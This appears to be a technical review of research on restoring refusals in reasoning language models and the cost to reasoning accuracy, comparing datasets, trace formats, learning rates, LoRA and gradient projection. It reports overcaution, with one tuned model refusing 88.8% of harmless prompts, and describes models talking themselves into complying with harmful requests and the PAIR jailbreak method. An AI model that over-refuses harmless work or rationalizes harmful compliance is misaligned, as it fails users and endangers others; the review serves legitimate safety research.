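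Four of the five models improved on the averages Zhang and colleagues report, but those averages include TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods and isn't what people usually mean by reasoning. Without it, four of the five models got slightly worse, with an average change of −0.7 points. LiveCodeBench scores fell at every model size, by about two points on average, so there is probably a small real loss in coding. The subtitle's claim of safety "without compromising reasoning capability" is a little too strong, though the loss is tiny compared with the Georgia Tech losses.

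The safety gains were large. StrongREJECT can also be graded from 0 to 1 by how fully a model complies. On its plain requests, all five models' scores fell from between 0.25 and 0.62 to 0.00. Under PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, the 32B model's score fell from 0.73 to 0.27.

After safety training, both models refused more harmless prompts, a drawback that doesn't appear in their reasoning scores. The 7B model went from fully refusing 8.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts to fully refusing 88.8%, while its MATH-500 score went up. The 32B model's rate rose much less, from 4.8% to 18.8%. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is the lack of harmless requests in their training set.

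Zhang and colleagues also tested the 8B version of SafeChain's model. Jiang and colleagues had reported its most impressive result, a 27-point gain on AIME, from 16.7% to 43.3%. Zhang and colleagues instead measured a fall from 50.6% to 40.5%. The two groups' scores after tuning are similar, so the apparent gain came from the unusually low score that Jiang and colleagues reported before tuning.

### Why the cost might be low

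All three groups think the form of the training examples matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues argue, against the Georgia Tech experiments, that short refusals clash with the way a reasoning model normally writes, and that this mismatch produces the trade-off between safety and usefulness. By this reasoning, a trace that reads like the model's own thinking shouldn't disturb the model much.

A few hundred examples could plausibly be enough if a model already recognizes harmful requests, since safety tuning then only has to change how it responds to them. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, asked several reasoning models whether the requests in StrongREJECT were safe, and the models correctly labeled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. Yet the same models complied with most of these requests when a user made them. In many cases, the model first generated a justification for complying.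 For example, when asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses.

### Do the results carry over to other models?

One objection is that all three groups tested a favorable case. They measured reasoning only on R1-Distill models, and the safety traces came from R1 itself or, for SafeChain, from the largest R1-Distill model. These models had already trained on so much of R1's output that another thousand examples in the same style would change them very little. Other models might lose more of their reasoning ability.

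*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) provides some support for this. The study trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture, on STAR-1. On AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions graded from 0 to 1, the R1-Distill model gained 0.39 and Granite only 0.02. Granite was safer to begin with and had less room to improve, but it didn't reach the maximum score, because the R1-Distill model finished above it. STAR-1's text was also more predictable for the R1-Distill model, judging by the probabilities each model gave to its own least likely words. These results concern how much safety STAR-1 adds, so they are only indirect evidence of whether it harms reasoning.

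The safety gains carry over to at least one model outside the family. *STAR-S* (2026) compares the three sets on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. STAR-1 raised the average safety score on jailbreak prompts from 21% to 62%, and the RealSafe-R1 data raised it to 86%. SafeChain barely helped against jailbreaks and lowered the score on plain harmful requests from 94% to 77%.

The claim that these sets preserve reasoning needs some qualification even on R1-Distill models. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) still describes both SafeChain and STAR-1 as preserving reasoning. But when Jia and colleagues tested the 7B model, STAR-1 largely preserved its AIME scores and noticeably lowered its GPQA score, and SafeChain did worse than STAR-1. They were arguing for reinforcement learning as an alternative, so they had some interest in finding a loss. However, Wang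 and colleagues' own results also show a drop on GPQA for this model, from 46.0% to 41.4%.

The most puzzling evidence comes from s1.1-7B. Xie and colleagues found that training on STAR-1 lowered this model's reasoning accuracy by 17 points, far more than it did for any R1-Distill model. Yong and Bach mixed the same safety set into s1.1's original training data and retrained the model from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. As few as 50 STAR-1 examples raised its refusal rate above 95%, with no loss on GPQA or MATH-500. Similarity between the safety traces and the model's original reasoning data can't explain the difference, because R1 wrote both in both experiments. But the experiments differed in how many safety examples they used, when the model saw them, and how intensively it was trained.

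## How the training recipe changes the cost

Training on STAR-1 lowered the reasoning accuracy of s1.1-7B far more than that of the R1-Distill models. This may be partly because Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B at five times the learning rate that Wang and colleagues used.

A team restoring refusals has to decide how much reasoning its training examples should contain, how hard to train on them, and how many of the model's weights to let change. These choices all affect reasoning accuracy, and some settings lower it without making the model any safer.

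### Long, short and empty thinking traces

Wang and colleagues published only safety scores for STAR-1 without its thinking traces. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, compared trace formats on both safety and reasoning. (This is a different group from the one that made RealSafe-R1, whose first author is also named Zhang.)

They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and collected refusals in several formats. Each training set had 1,000 refusals, plus 100 harmless requests with ordinary R1 responses. Four of the formats matter most here:

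- Long traces, which R1 wrote under instructions to look for risks first and, on finding one, to refuse at once without considering other ways to help.
- Short traces, in which GPT-4o reasoned briefly about whether the request was harmful. These responses were about 40% as long as the ones with long traces.
- Template traces, in which GPT-4o checked the request against a fixed list of eight kinds of harm.
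- Empty traces, with nothing between the thinking tags and always the same one-sentence refusal after them.

The first table shows each model's average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, in percent.

| Model | Before | Long | Short | Template | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.4 | 58.9 | 59.7 | 57.4 | 58.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 | 45.3 | 44.3 |
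| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 | 76.6 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 66.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.5 | 73.4 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 54.4 |

The second shows harmful scores for the same models. Each score is an average over 50 harmful questions asked in three ways: plainly, with persuasive rewording, and under the PAIR attack.

| Model | Before | Long | Short | Template | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 63.3 |
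| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0 | 6.7 | 12.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 26.7 |

Averaged over the four models, reasoning accuracy fell by 2.1 points with long traces, 1.1 with short ones, 0.7 with the template and 8.8 with empty traces. The differences among the first three are too small to rank them, but a trace evidently doesn't have to be long to protect reasoning or produce refusals.

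Zhang and colleagues explain the success of short traces by comparing what each format contains. When a model is asked how to make the poison ricin, the steps in a short trace are identifying the request, noting that ricin is a highly toxic biological weapon, and concluding that the model should refuse. A long trace includes the same steps and also other readings of the request, such as that the user is only curious, but these rarely change the decision.

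They can even do harm. The team also trained models on traces that R1 wrote without special instructions, after discarding any that a safety classifier rated unsafe. These models stayed fairly easy to attack, with harmful scores between 31 and 58. In many of the traces, R1 rejected the dangerous core of a request but left open whether to go along with its framing, for example by writing a detective scene without the bomb-making steps. The classifier passed these traces, so their share rose from 33% before filtering to 66% after. In a test with 250 examples on the 7B model, removing them along with all other risky traces cut the harmful score from 45% to 21%, while removing only the other risky traces didn't help.

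### What goes wrong with empty traces

Empty traces lowered both models' scores sharply, but on different benchmarks. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH-500, a loss of 200 problems, and from 71.7% to 52.5% on AIME, while its LiveCodeBench score rose slightly. Qwen3-14B instead fell from 63.9% to 25.9% on LiveCodeBench, a loss of 63 problems out of 166, while its AIME score stayed the same and its MATH-500 score dropped by less than two points.

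The models more likely learned to skip their thinking on some kinds of prompts than lost a general ability to reason, since a general loss should have lowered both mathematics and programming scores. Zhang and colleagues observe that a model trained this way leaves its trace empty when it recognizes a harmful request and otherwise thinks as usual. If that habit spread to mathematics in one model and programming in another, the scores would look much like these.

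The 7B model kept all of its reasoning accuracy with empty traces, but it gave just as many harmful answers as before, so this result isn't evidence that empty traces can restore refusals without reducing accuracy. On the 32B model, empty traces lowered accuracy by 19 points and left a harmful score of 26.7, while short traces raised accuracy and lowered the harmful score to 1.3.

Empty traces produced the safest model only on Qwen3-14B, and the template did nearly as well there. With empty traces, the model had a harmful score of 1.3 and lost 13.2 points of accuracy. With the template, it had a harmful score of 2.7 and lost 1.0 point.

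The empty-trace set also differs from the others in that all its refusals are identical. Perhaps training on one sentence a thousand times harms a model, whatever the trace contains. The template results are evidence against this, since those traces are also highly repetitive and did little damage, although they do vary with the request.

DirectRefusal, in which every trace is the same single sentence, is close to the empty format. Huang and colleagues at Georgia Tech found that training on it lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's GPQA score by 15 points. Zhang and colleagues found that training the same model on empty traces hurt its mathematics even more, so at least part of the loss in the Georgia Tech experiments probably came from the lack of reasoning in the traces.

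### The Llama exception

Zhang and colleagues' claim that "the reasoning performance remains largely unaffected" with their long traces holds for the two R1-Distill-Qwen models, but not for R1-Distill-Llama-8B or Qwen3-14B. R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 5.3 points with long traces and 4.4 with short ones, and Qwen3-14B lost at least three points with each.

With long traces, the Llama model gives 37 fewer correct answers on MATH-500 and ten fewer on LiveCodeBench, and its AIME score drops slightly. This looks like more than chance, but the model's starting score on MATH-500 is strangely low. Zhang and colleagues put it at 63.8%, while Wang and colleagues measured 81.0% for the same untouched model and the RealSafe-R1 team measured 91.3%. The low figure suggests that the prompt or the grading suited this model badly. If so, a small change in how the model formats its answers could move the score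 by several points.

The content of the long traces also affected the results. When R1 wrote them under the simpler RealSafe-R1 instructions, which only call for refusing requests with an obvious risk, the Llama model lost 0.9 points and Qwen3-14B lost nothing. The harmful scores were somewhat higher, at 10.7 and 13.3, but still far below the original 60. Stricter instructions may therefore slightly weaken reasoning, though the results for the two R1-Distill-Qwen models don't clearly show this.

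### Learning rate and number of examples

Zhang and colleagues also trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at several learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, with three trace formats. The best rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁶ the model reasoned slightly better but gave many more harmful answers, as one would expect if training had barely changed the model.

At learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁶, reasoning accuracy fell markedly and harmful answers became more common. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models lose accuracy in exchange for safety.

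The best rate for one 7B model is a useful reference point, though it may not be the best for others. Wang and colleagues trained at twice this rate, and Huang and colleagues at ten times this rate.

The number of examples mattered much less. The 7B model's reasoning accuracy stayed about the same with 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 refusals, while its harmful score was much lower with 1,000 than with 100. Xie and colleagues saw accuracy collapse as they added DirectRefusal examples, but they were training at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ on one-line traces. Adding more refusals seems to reduce reasoning accuracy only when the training on each one already does damage.

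### Comparing the dose of training

How far the weights move in total depends on the number of steps as well as the learning rate. A rough measure of this dose is

D = E × ⌈N/B⌉ × η,

where N is the number of examples, B is the batch size (how many examples the model processes before each update), E is the number of epochs and η is the peak learning rate. The brackets mean rounding up.

Most of these teams used AdamW, a training algorithm that rescales each update so that a weight typically moves by no more than about the learning rate in one step. D is therefore a rough ceiling on how far a weight can move during training.

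For STAR-1, Wang and colleagues used batches of 128, so a thousand examples make eight batches and five epochs take 40 steps. At a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵, D is 0.0004.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also trained for five epochs when they fully fine-tuned R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on DirectRefusal. They used four GPUs with two examples on each, so the batch size was eight if they updated the weights after every pass. At that batch size, a thousand examples take 125 steps per epoch, or 625 steps over five epochs. Their learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, so D is about 0.031, or 78 times the dose for STAR-1.

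| Training run | Steps | Peak rate | D | Relative to STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 on R1-Distill models | 40 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0004 | 1 |
| Trace-format study at its best rate, one to five epochs | 23–115 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001–0.0006 | 0.3–1.4 |
| Georgia Tech experiments, batch of 128 down to 8 | 40–625 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.002–0.031 | 5–78 |
| DirectRefusal, full fine-tuning of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 625 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.031 | 78 |

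Two rows contain ranges because each paper leaves out a setting. Zhang and colleagues give a batch size of 48 but no number of epochs, and Huang and colleagues give the number of epochs but no batch size. Even if Huang and colleagues used the same batch size as STAR-1, their dose was five times as high as STAR-1's. If they used batches of eight, their dose was as high as Xue and Mirzasoleiman's.

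This is a crude index. It doesn't account for most teams lowering the learning rate during training, which roughly halves the true total. It also counts every step as a move in the same direction, although updates from small batches are noisy and partly cancel out. A 78-fold difference in D therefore doesn't mean that the weights moved 78 times as far, let alone that the damage was 78 times as great.

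There is some theoretical support for counting steps and rates together. Sun and colleagues show that when a model is trained on safety and reasoning at once and the two objectives pull the weights in conflicting directions, the reasoning lost in each step is proportional to the learning rate, at least for small steps. Added up over a whole run, these losses grow with D. The analysis concerns reinforcement learning, but the same first-order argument applies to any training that moves weights along a gradient.

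Zhang and colleagues independently tested the finished STAR-1 models, which were trained with a low-dose recipe, against the untouched R1-Distill models. After safety tuning, the 7B model's score rose from 58.4% to 58.9%, and the 32B model's fell from 73.5% to 70.6%. Wang and colleagues had found the reverse, a three-point loss at 7B and a small gain at 32B. Since the two groups disagree about which model got worse, the real effects are probably small.

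The learning rate and the format of the traces both matter, and neither alone explains the published losses. Zhang and colleagues apparently compared formats at the low rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and empty traces still lowered a MATH-500 score by 40 points. Xie and colleagues used STAR-1's full traces but trained at 5 × 10⁻⁵, and their model lost 17 points. The worst result in the literature, a 39-point loss on s1.1-7B, combines one-line traces with the high rate.

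Separating the two causes properly would require training the same model on DirectRefusal and on STAR-1, each at a high and a low learning rate. Both Huang and colleagues and Xue and Mirzasoleiman used DirectRefusal only at 5 × 10⁻⁵, so their experiments can't show how much accuracy a model would lose from full fine-tuning on it at a lower rate.

### Letting fewer weights change

Xue and Mirzasoleiman kept the high rate and the one-line traces but restricted the update. LoRA's addition to a frozen weight matrix W is a scaled product of two thin matrices:

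W′ = W + (α/r) B A.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only B and A, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The rank r limits how many independent directions the addition can use.

A rank of 1 is a severe restriction. A matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns has 25 million weights, but a rank-1 addition to it has only 10,000 trainable numbers. The addition changes the output only by one fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the input points in one particular direction.

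Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained each of their three R1-Distill models (7B, 8B and 14B) twice, once with five epochs of full fine-tuning and once with ten epochs of rank-1 LoRA. They saved each model after every epoch and tested every saved version on StrongREJECT, AIME 2024, GPQA and two sets of short Python problems. For the reasoning tests, they sampled eight responses to each question and averaged the results.

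LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, with little of the damage to reasoning, and the 7B model even improved at reasoning. The results looked the same when safety was measured on BeaverTails instead. LoRA also needed only two graphics processors for the 7B model, while full fine-tuning used four.

LoRA reduces the risk to reasoning but doesn't remove it. The 14B model still scored slightly lower than the original on AIME and both programming tests, and the 8B model did slightly worse on AIME. Lee and colleagues' 8B model lost almost five points with LoRA and the same refusals.

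By the dose index, LoRA should have been harsher than full fine-tuning. With a batch size of four and ten epochs, it ran for about 2,500 steps, four times as many as full fine-tuning, at the same learning rate. So shorter training doesn't explain LoRA's advantage. But the learning rates aren't directly comparable, because LoRA applies its rate to the factors B and A, not to the model's weights.

This makes the comparison less decisive than it looks. The rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is ten times what Zhang and colleagues found best for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models in the LoRA experiments. That rate is probably too high for full fine-tuning, so the large advantage Xue and Mirzasoleiman found for LoRA doesn't show that it would do better than full fine-tuning at a suitable rate.

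### How small the update can be

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then used the 14B model to look for the smallest update that would work. For each setting, they trained for ten epochs and kept only the Pareto frontier, the versions that no other version beat on both safety and reasoning.

The first comparison was between LoRA ranks. A rank of 1 gave the best combinations of safety and AIME accuracy, and was the best or close to it on GPQA. For a small team, this means the cheapest version of LoRA is enough. The result is also relevant to whether refusing and reasoning compete in principle.

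They next varied which parts of the network to change. Each layer of these models has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each position. Changing only the feed-forward blocks worked about as well as changing both. A feed-forward block contains three weight matrices: the up, gate and down projections. Changing only the up projection worked as well as changing the whole block on mathematics and science, and slightly better on programming. Changing only the down projection did noticeably worse. They do not know why the up projection works best.

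Finally, they changed only 16 of the model's 48 layers at a time. Changing the middle layers, 17 to 32, worked as well as changing all 48 on AIME and GPQA and only slightly worse on programming. Changing layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40 gave worse results. This fits earlier research that located the internal signals for refusal in the middle layers of language models. The three ranges overlap, though, so the experiment can't show exactly which layers matter.

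Choosing the best versions after seeing their test scores slightly inflates the results for every setting, because some versions will have scored well by chance. This matters for small differences, such as the one between the up projection and the full block, but much less for the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, which appears on all three models and in both mathematics and code.

Part of that gap in programming may come from refusals rather than weaker reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that their fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless programming questions. The standard test software starts each answer with a stock phrase that pushes the model into writing code. This hides the refusals, so Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the phrase.

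### Why a small update might spare reasoning

Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that full fine-tuning disturbs reasoning because it changes the weights in far more directions than refusals require. They measured this with the stable rank of the change ΔW in each matrix,

stable rank = ‖ΔW‖²_F / ‖ΔW‖²₂,

where the numerator is the sum of the squares of all the entries and the denominator is the squared strength of the single strongest direction. If one direction accounts for the whole change, the stable rank is 1. In most layers of the fully fine-tuned 14B model it was between about 40 and 100. Since a rank-1 update is enough to restore refusals, most of those directions seem to have been unnecessary.

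This doesn't show that the unnecessary directions harmed reasoning. The paper tested that explanation by measuring how much each update overlapped with the directions most prominent in the model's original weights. LoRA's updates overlapped less than those from full fine-tuning in most parts of the network, though sometimes only slightly.

They also tried to reduce the overlap further. Adding a penalty for it during training made no significant difference. Removing the overlapping part of the update after training improved the results on AIME, GPQA and one programming test, but slightly worsened them on the other programming test. It also weakened the refusals, so they had to scale up the rest of the update to compensate. They call these results preliminary. If overlap were the main cause of the damage, reducing it should have helped more reliably.

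Their other argument is mathematical. They model the network as a single matrix W that has learned an old task, which stands for reasoning, and must now learn a new one, which stands for safety. The two tasks use perpendicular directions. The training loss on the new task works out as

L(W) = s² ‖P(W − Θ)‖² + σ² ‖(I − P)W‖².

Here Θ is the correct matrix for the new task, P picks out the directions that task uses, and s and σ are the strengths of the signal and noise in its training data. The first term falls as the model learns the new task. The second falls as the weights in all other directions shrink, because on this data they only pass noise through to the output. Those directions hold everything the model learned about the old task, so full fine-tuning to zero loss teaches it the new task perfectly and erases the old one.

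LoRA can't do this, because its rank is limited. Suppose the new task needs a rank of r₀ and the team allows a rank of r. Training uses r₀ of these to learn the new task and spends the excess, r − r₀, on erasing the strongest directions of the old task. Apart from a term that becomes negligible when the noise is weak, the resulting loss on the old task is at most

C × (r − r₀) / m,

where C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the old task completely, and m is the stable rank of the old task's matrix. If the old task is spread over about 118 directions, one excess rank costs less than 1% of C. If it's concentrated in little more than one, the same excess can cost most of C. Xue and Mirzasoleiman ran simulations with both values and found that many ranks preserved both tasks when m was 118.5, and no rank did when m was 1.2.

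They argue that reasoning is complex enough to be spread over many directions, which would explain why LoRA protects it. As a check, they tuned a small chat model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests while trying to preserve its ability to follow instructions, which they take to be simpler than reasoning. LoRA no longer gave a good combination of safety and usefulness, as their theory predicts. But the chat model is also much smaller than the reasoning models, and they used different tests of usefulness, so other explanations are possible.

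The theory describes only the end point of training, but the same equation implies that stopping early can preserve most of the old task's weights. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of η, each step multiplies the remaining error on the new task by 1 − 2ηs² and the old task's weights by 1 − 2ησ². If s² = 1, σ² = 0.01 and η = 0.1, then after 20 steps the error on the new task is about 1% of its starting size, and the old weights are still at 96% of theirs. After 1,000 steps, the old weights are down to 14%.

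In this simple model, full fine-tuning can also restore safety with little loss of reasoning ability, provided that the signal is much stronger than the noise and training stops soon enough. That agrees with the results of STAR-1, which used full fine-tuning for only 40 steps and lost little reasoning ability. LoRA and a low dose may be two ways of preventing the same damage. If so, choosing between them matters less than avoiding long, aggressive training of every weight.

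### Steering updates away from reasoning

LoRA limits the size of the safety-training update but doesn't control which neurons or directions it changes. Several newer methods try to control this directly.

*SafeEvo* (2026) introduces a method called Safety Circuit Alignment. It first identifies the neurons that already take part in refusals before any safety training, then adds a LoRA update that reaches only those neurons. In effect the new weights are

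W′ = W + M B A,

where M is a fixed matrix that has a 1 on its diagonal for each neuron in the refusal circuit and a 0 for each of the others. Neurons outside the circuit never receive an update. The team can still choose its usual training objective, because the method changes only where the update may go. Its starting point is a base language model, so it offers only indirect evidence about distilled reasoning models, whose reasoning training may have altered the neurons involved in refusals.

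A method can also leave every neuron open to change but protect what the model does with particular inputs. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025), the researchers collect the internal signals that general-purpose prompts produce at a given layer and store them as the columns of a matrix K. They then allow only changes Δ for which ΔK = 0. It follows that

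(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK,

so the layer gives exactly the same output for those signals as it did before safety training. They use this constraint in reinforcement learning, projecting each safety update onto the permitted directions.

The guarantee holds only for the signals in K, so an update can satisfy the equation and still disturb the model on a kind of problem that the sample of prompts missed. Long thinking traces make it harder for the sample to cover enough cases, since a model may pass through thousands of different internal states while solving one problem. But if the sample is so varied that it uses every available direction, the equation permits no update.

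Sun and colleagues protect the reasoning objective itself. During reinforcement learning they compute one gradient for reasoning, g_r, and another for safety, g_s. When the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient. The standard way to do this is

g̃_s = g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r,

which leaves a safety update at right angles to the reasoning gradient. To a first approximation, a step in that direction doesn't affect reasoning at all. The approximation holds for small steps, so even this method needs a moderate learning rate.

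Removing the conflict also removes some of the safety training. If the two gradients are 120 degrees apart, the projected safety gradient keeps 87% of its length. At 170 degrees it keeps only 17%, and the model learns to refuse much more slowly. To limit this loss, Sun and colleagues adjust the mix of reasoning training to keep the conflict small. Their method therefore needs both harmful requests and reasoning problems with answers that a program can check throughout safety training, while a team that uses rank-1 LoRA needs only the refusals.

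## Whether training on the model's own words removes the cost

LoRA and gradient projection limit how a safety set changes the weights, but a team can also change the safety set. Most sets contain refusals that another model wrote, and several research groups suspect that reasoning suffers because the model has to imitate text unlike its own. If they are right, a team could restore refusals with almost no loss in reasoning by training the model on refusals it wrote itself.

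The training formula makes it plausible that training on the model's own words avoids the loss in reasoning ability. The gradient on each target token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so a token at 5% gets 19 times the gradient of one at 95%. Text from another model contains many improbable tokens that have nothing to do with safety, such as that model's favorite phrases, so training on it changes how the model writes as well as what it refuses. This argument is only approximate, because AdamW partly evens out the size of the updates.

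### Rewriting an existing safety set

Xie and colleagues tested the hypothesis in February 2026 with a method they call distribution-grounded refinement (DGR). They take an existing safety dataset and ask the model they are about to train to rewrite each thinking trace, then each answer, in its own words. Some rewrites fail because the model reasons past a limit of 5,000 tokens or comments on the instruction instead of following it. They use a length check and a keyword search to find these failures and replace them with the original text. They then fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, with the same settings as for the original dataset.

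Before safety tuning, s1.1-7B had an average accuracy of 57.8% and a safety rate of 38.3%. The table compares the results of training it on the original and rewritten sets.

| Safety set | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten text | Share of loss recovered | Safety rate, original text | Safety rate, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% | 99.5 | 96.3 |
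| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Rewriting helped with all three sets, but the model still ended 9 to 16 points below where it started. The results for s1.1-32B were similar. With DirectRefusal, rewriting cut that model's loss from 21 points to 8.

The small gain from rewriting STAR-1 is a problem for the hypothesis. s1.1 learned to reason from the same teacher that wrote STAR-1's traces, so the set probably resembled the model's own writing from the start. That would explain why rewriting it helped so little. But if so, unfamiliar text can't be the main reason for the loss, most of which remained after the rewrite. The high learning rate is again the likelier cause.

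Rewriting the DirectRefusal data probably changed more than its style. Every example has the same one-sentence trace, and a reasoning model asked to rephrase it each time will tend to produce longer and more varied text. So rewriting by another model might have helped just as much.

The scores are also sensitive to small details. When Xie and colleagues changed "This is" to "Below is" in the instruction for rewriting answers, average accuracy after DirectRefusal fell by two points and MATH-500 accuracy by seven. The three-point gain with STAR-1 could therefore easily be due to chance.

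### Does drift explain the loss?

Xie and colleagues also report that a model loses more accuracy the further it drifts from its original behavior. In one experiment, they trained on 600 DirectRefusal examples and varied the share that the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as that share went from 0% to 100%. The number of examples stayed the same, so the amount of training can't explain the difference.

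To measure drift, they compared the tuned model's answers on MATH-500 with the original model's, looking at shared phrases and similarity of meaning. By most of these measures, similarity rose along with accuracy. This is weak evidence about what caused the drop in accuracy, because a model that stops solving math problems will write different answers regardless of what damaged it. A better test would measure how unfamiliar the safety text is to the model before training and check whether that predicts how much accuracy falls.

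Only one of the DGR runs showed no loss. It combined rewritten DirectRefusal examples with LoRA on a model compressed to four bits per weight, and ran on a single workstation graphics card. Average accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the original 57.8%, and the safety rate rose to 98.7%. But the run also used one-fifth of the usual learning rate, so the rewriting may not be what prevented the loss.

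A control run trained on the original text should have settled this, but it seems to have gone wrong. The control kept its accuracy, at 58.0%, but its safety rates on the three sets of harmful requests (28.0%, 38.0% and 48.8%) were identical to the untrained model's, as were its GSM8K and MMLU-Pro scores. Fifteen passes over a thousand refusals should have changed at least a few of the 663 responses used to calculate the safety rates. Perhaps the trained weights failed to load, or someone copied the figures from the wrong row. Without a working control, the experiment shows that a small amount of training can restore this model's refusals with no measurable loss of accuracy, but not that the model's own wording made the difference.

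### Letting the model write its own refusals

*ThinkSafe*, which Lee and colleagues released in January 2026, needs no existing refusals. The team puts an instruction before harmful prompts from SafeChain, telling the model that they are harmful and that it should refuse. The model then writes a thinking trace and a refusal. It also responds to SafeChain's harmless prompts, without the instruction. Llama Guard screens out unsafe responses, and the team trains the model on the rest with the instruction removed, so that it learns to refuse without being told to.

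Lee and colleagues support the method with an argument from KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let p be the model's distribution over responses to a given prompt, and α the share of those responses that the safety judge accepts. Let p⁺ be the distribution of the accepted responses alone, so that p(y) = α p⁺(y) for every accepted response y. Then for any safety set whose responses follow a distribution r and all pass the judge,

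KL(r ‖ p) = Σ r(y) log [r(y) / p(y)] = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺).

The first term depends only on how often the model already responds safely, so the choice of safety text cannot reduce it. The second is zero only when r equals p⁺, meaning the examples have the same distribution as the model's own safe responses. Any other distribution adds to the divergence.

A model that rarely refuses produces few safe responses to collect. SafeChain keeps a prompt only if all five responses to it are safe. If each response is safe with probability α, this rule keeps a fraction α⁵ of prompts, or about 3% when α is one half. The remaining prompts are mostly ones the model already handles well. Lee and colleagues tried this rule on Qwen3-8B without the refusal instruction, and the model became no safer.

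The instruction solves that problem but moves the text away from p⁺ because it favors some refusals over others. If it multiplied the probability of every safe response by the same factor, their relative frequencies would stay the same and there would be no extra divergence. Lee and colleagues prove that the extra divergence is at most the average of log(1 + V), where V measures how unevenly the instruction boosts the safe responses. ThinkSafe's text is closer to the model than a teacher's text is whenever the extra divergence is small enough.

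The proof concerns responses to prompts in the training set, but the safety tax appears on mathematics and science problems, which are mostly absent from that set. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that low divergence doesn't by itself determine how well the trained model performs, so their experiments matter more than the proof. They trained seven models with LoRA and compared the results with those from other safety sets. The first four numerical columns show average accuracy on AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA. The harmful scores are averages over three sets of harmful requests.

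| Model | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe | Harmful score before | Harmful score after ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0 | 39.9 | 41.7 | 44.0 | 62.6 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 64.4 | 46.6 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 73.9 | 74.6 | 77.2 | 29.8 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 26.0 | 5.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 53.8 | 53.5 | 52.2 | 57.3 | 67.0 | 55.9 |
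| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.2 | 69.3 | 68.2 | 69.6 | 57.9 | 39.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67.7 | 64.1 | 64.5 | 67.6 | 52.0 | 24.9 |

No model lost more than a point with ThinkSafe, and the average score rose by one point. SafeChain is the fairest comparison because it uses the same prompts, and models trained on it ended 2.6 points lower on average. Most of the 1.5B model's large gain came from AIME, where its score rose from 21% to 33%. A model can hardly learn competition mathematics from its own answers to safety prompts, so it may have become better at finishing its solutions.

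The method improved safety less on the R1-Distill models than on the larger Qwen3 models. After this training, R1-Distill-Llama-8B still responded harmfully a quarter of the time. STAR-1 reduced the model's harmful score to 14.1 but lowered its accuracy by three points.

Lee and colleagues' strongest evidence for the hypothesis comes from swapping data between two models of similar size. They had Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B each generate a ThinkSafe dataset, then trained each model on the other's. Both got worse at reasoning, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points. Imitating R1-Distill, the weaker reasoner, might explain part of that loss but not all of it, because Qwen3-1.7B ended at about 42%, well below R1-Distill's 53.8%.

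They also measured how unfamiliar each set was to the model before training, using perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability a model gives to each token. For Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's text had a perplexity of 1.55 and STAR-1's had 7.35, or typical token probabilities of about 65% and 14%. Qwen3-1.7B still scored slightly higher after training on STAR-1 than on ThinkSafe, which suggests that unfamiliar text alone isn't enough to damage reasoning.

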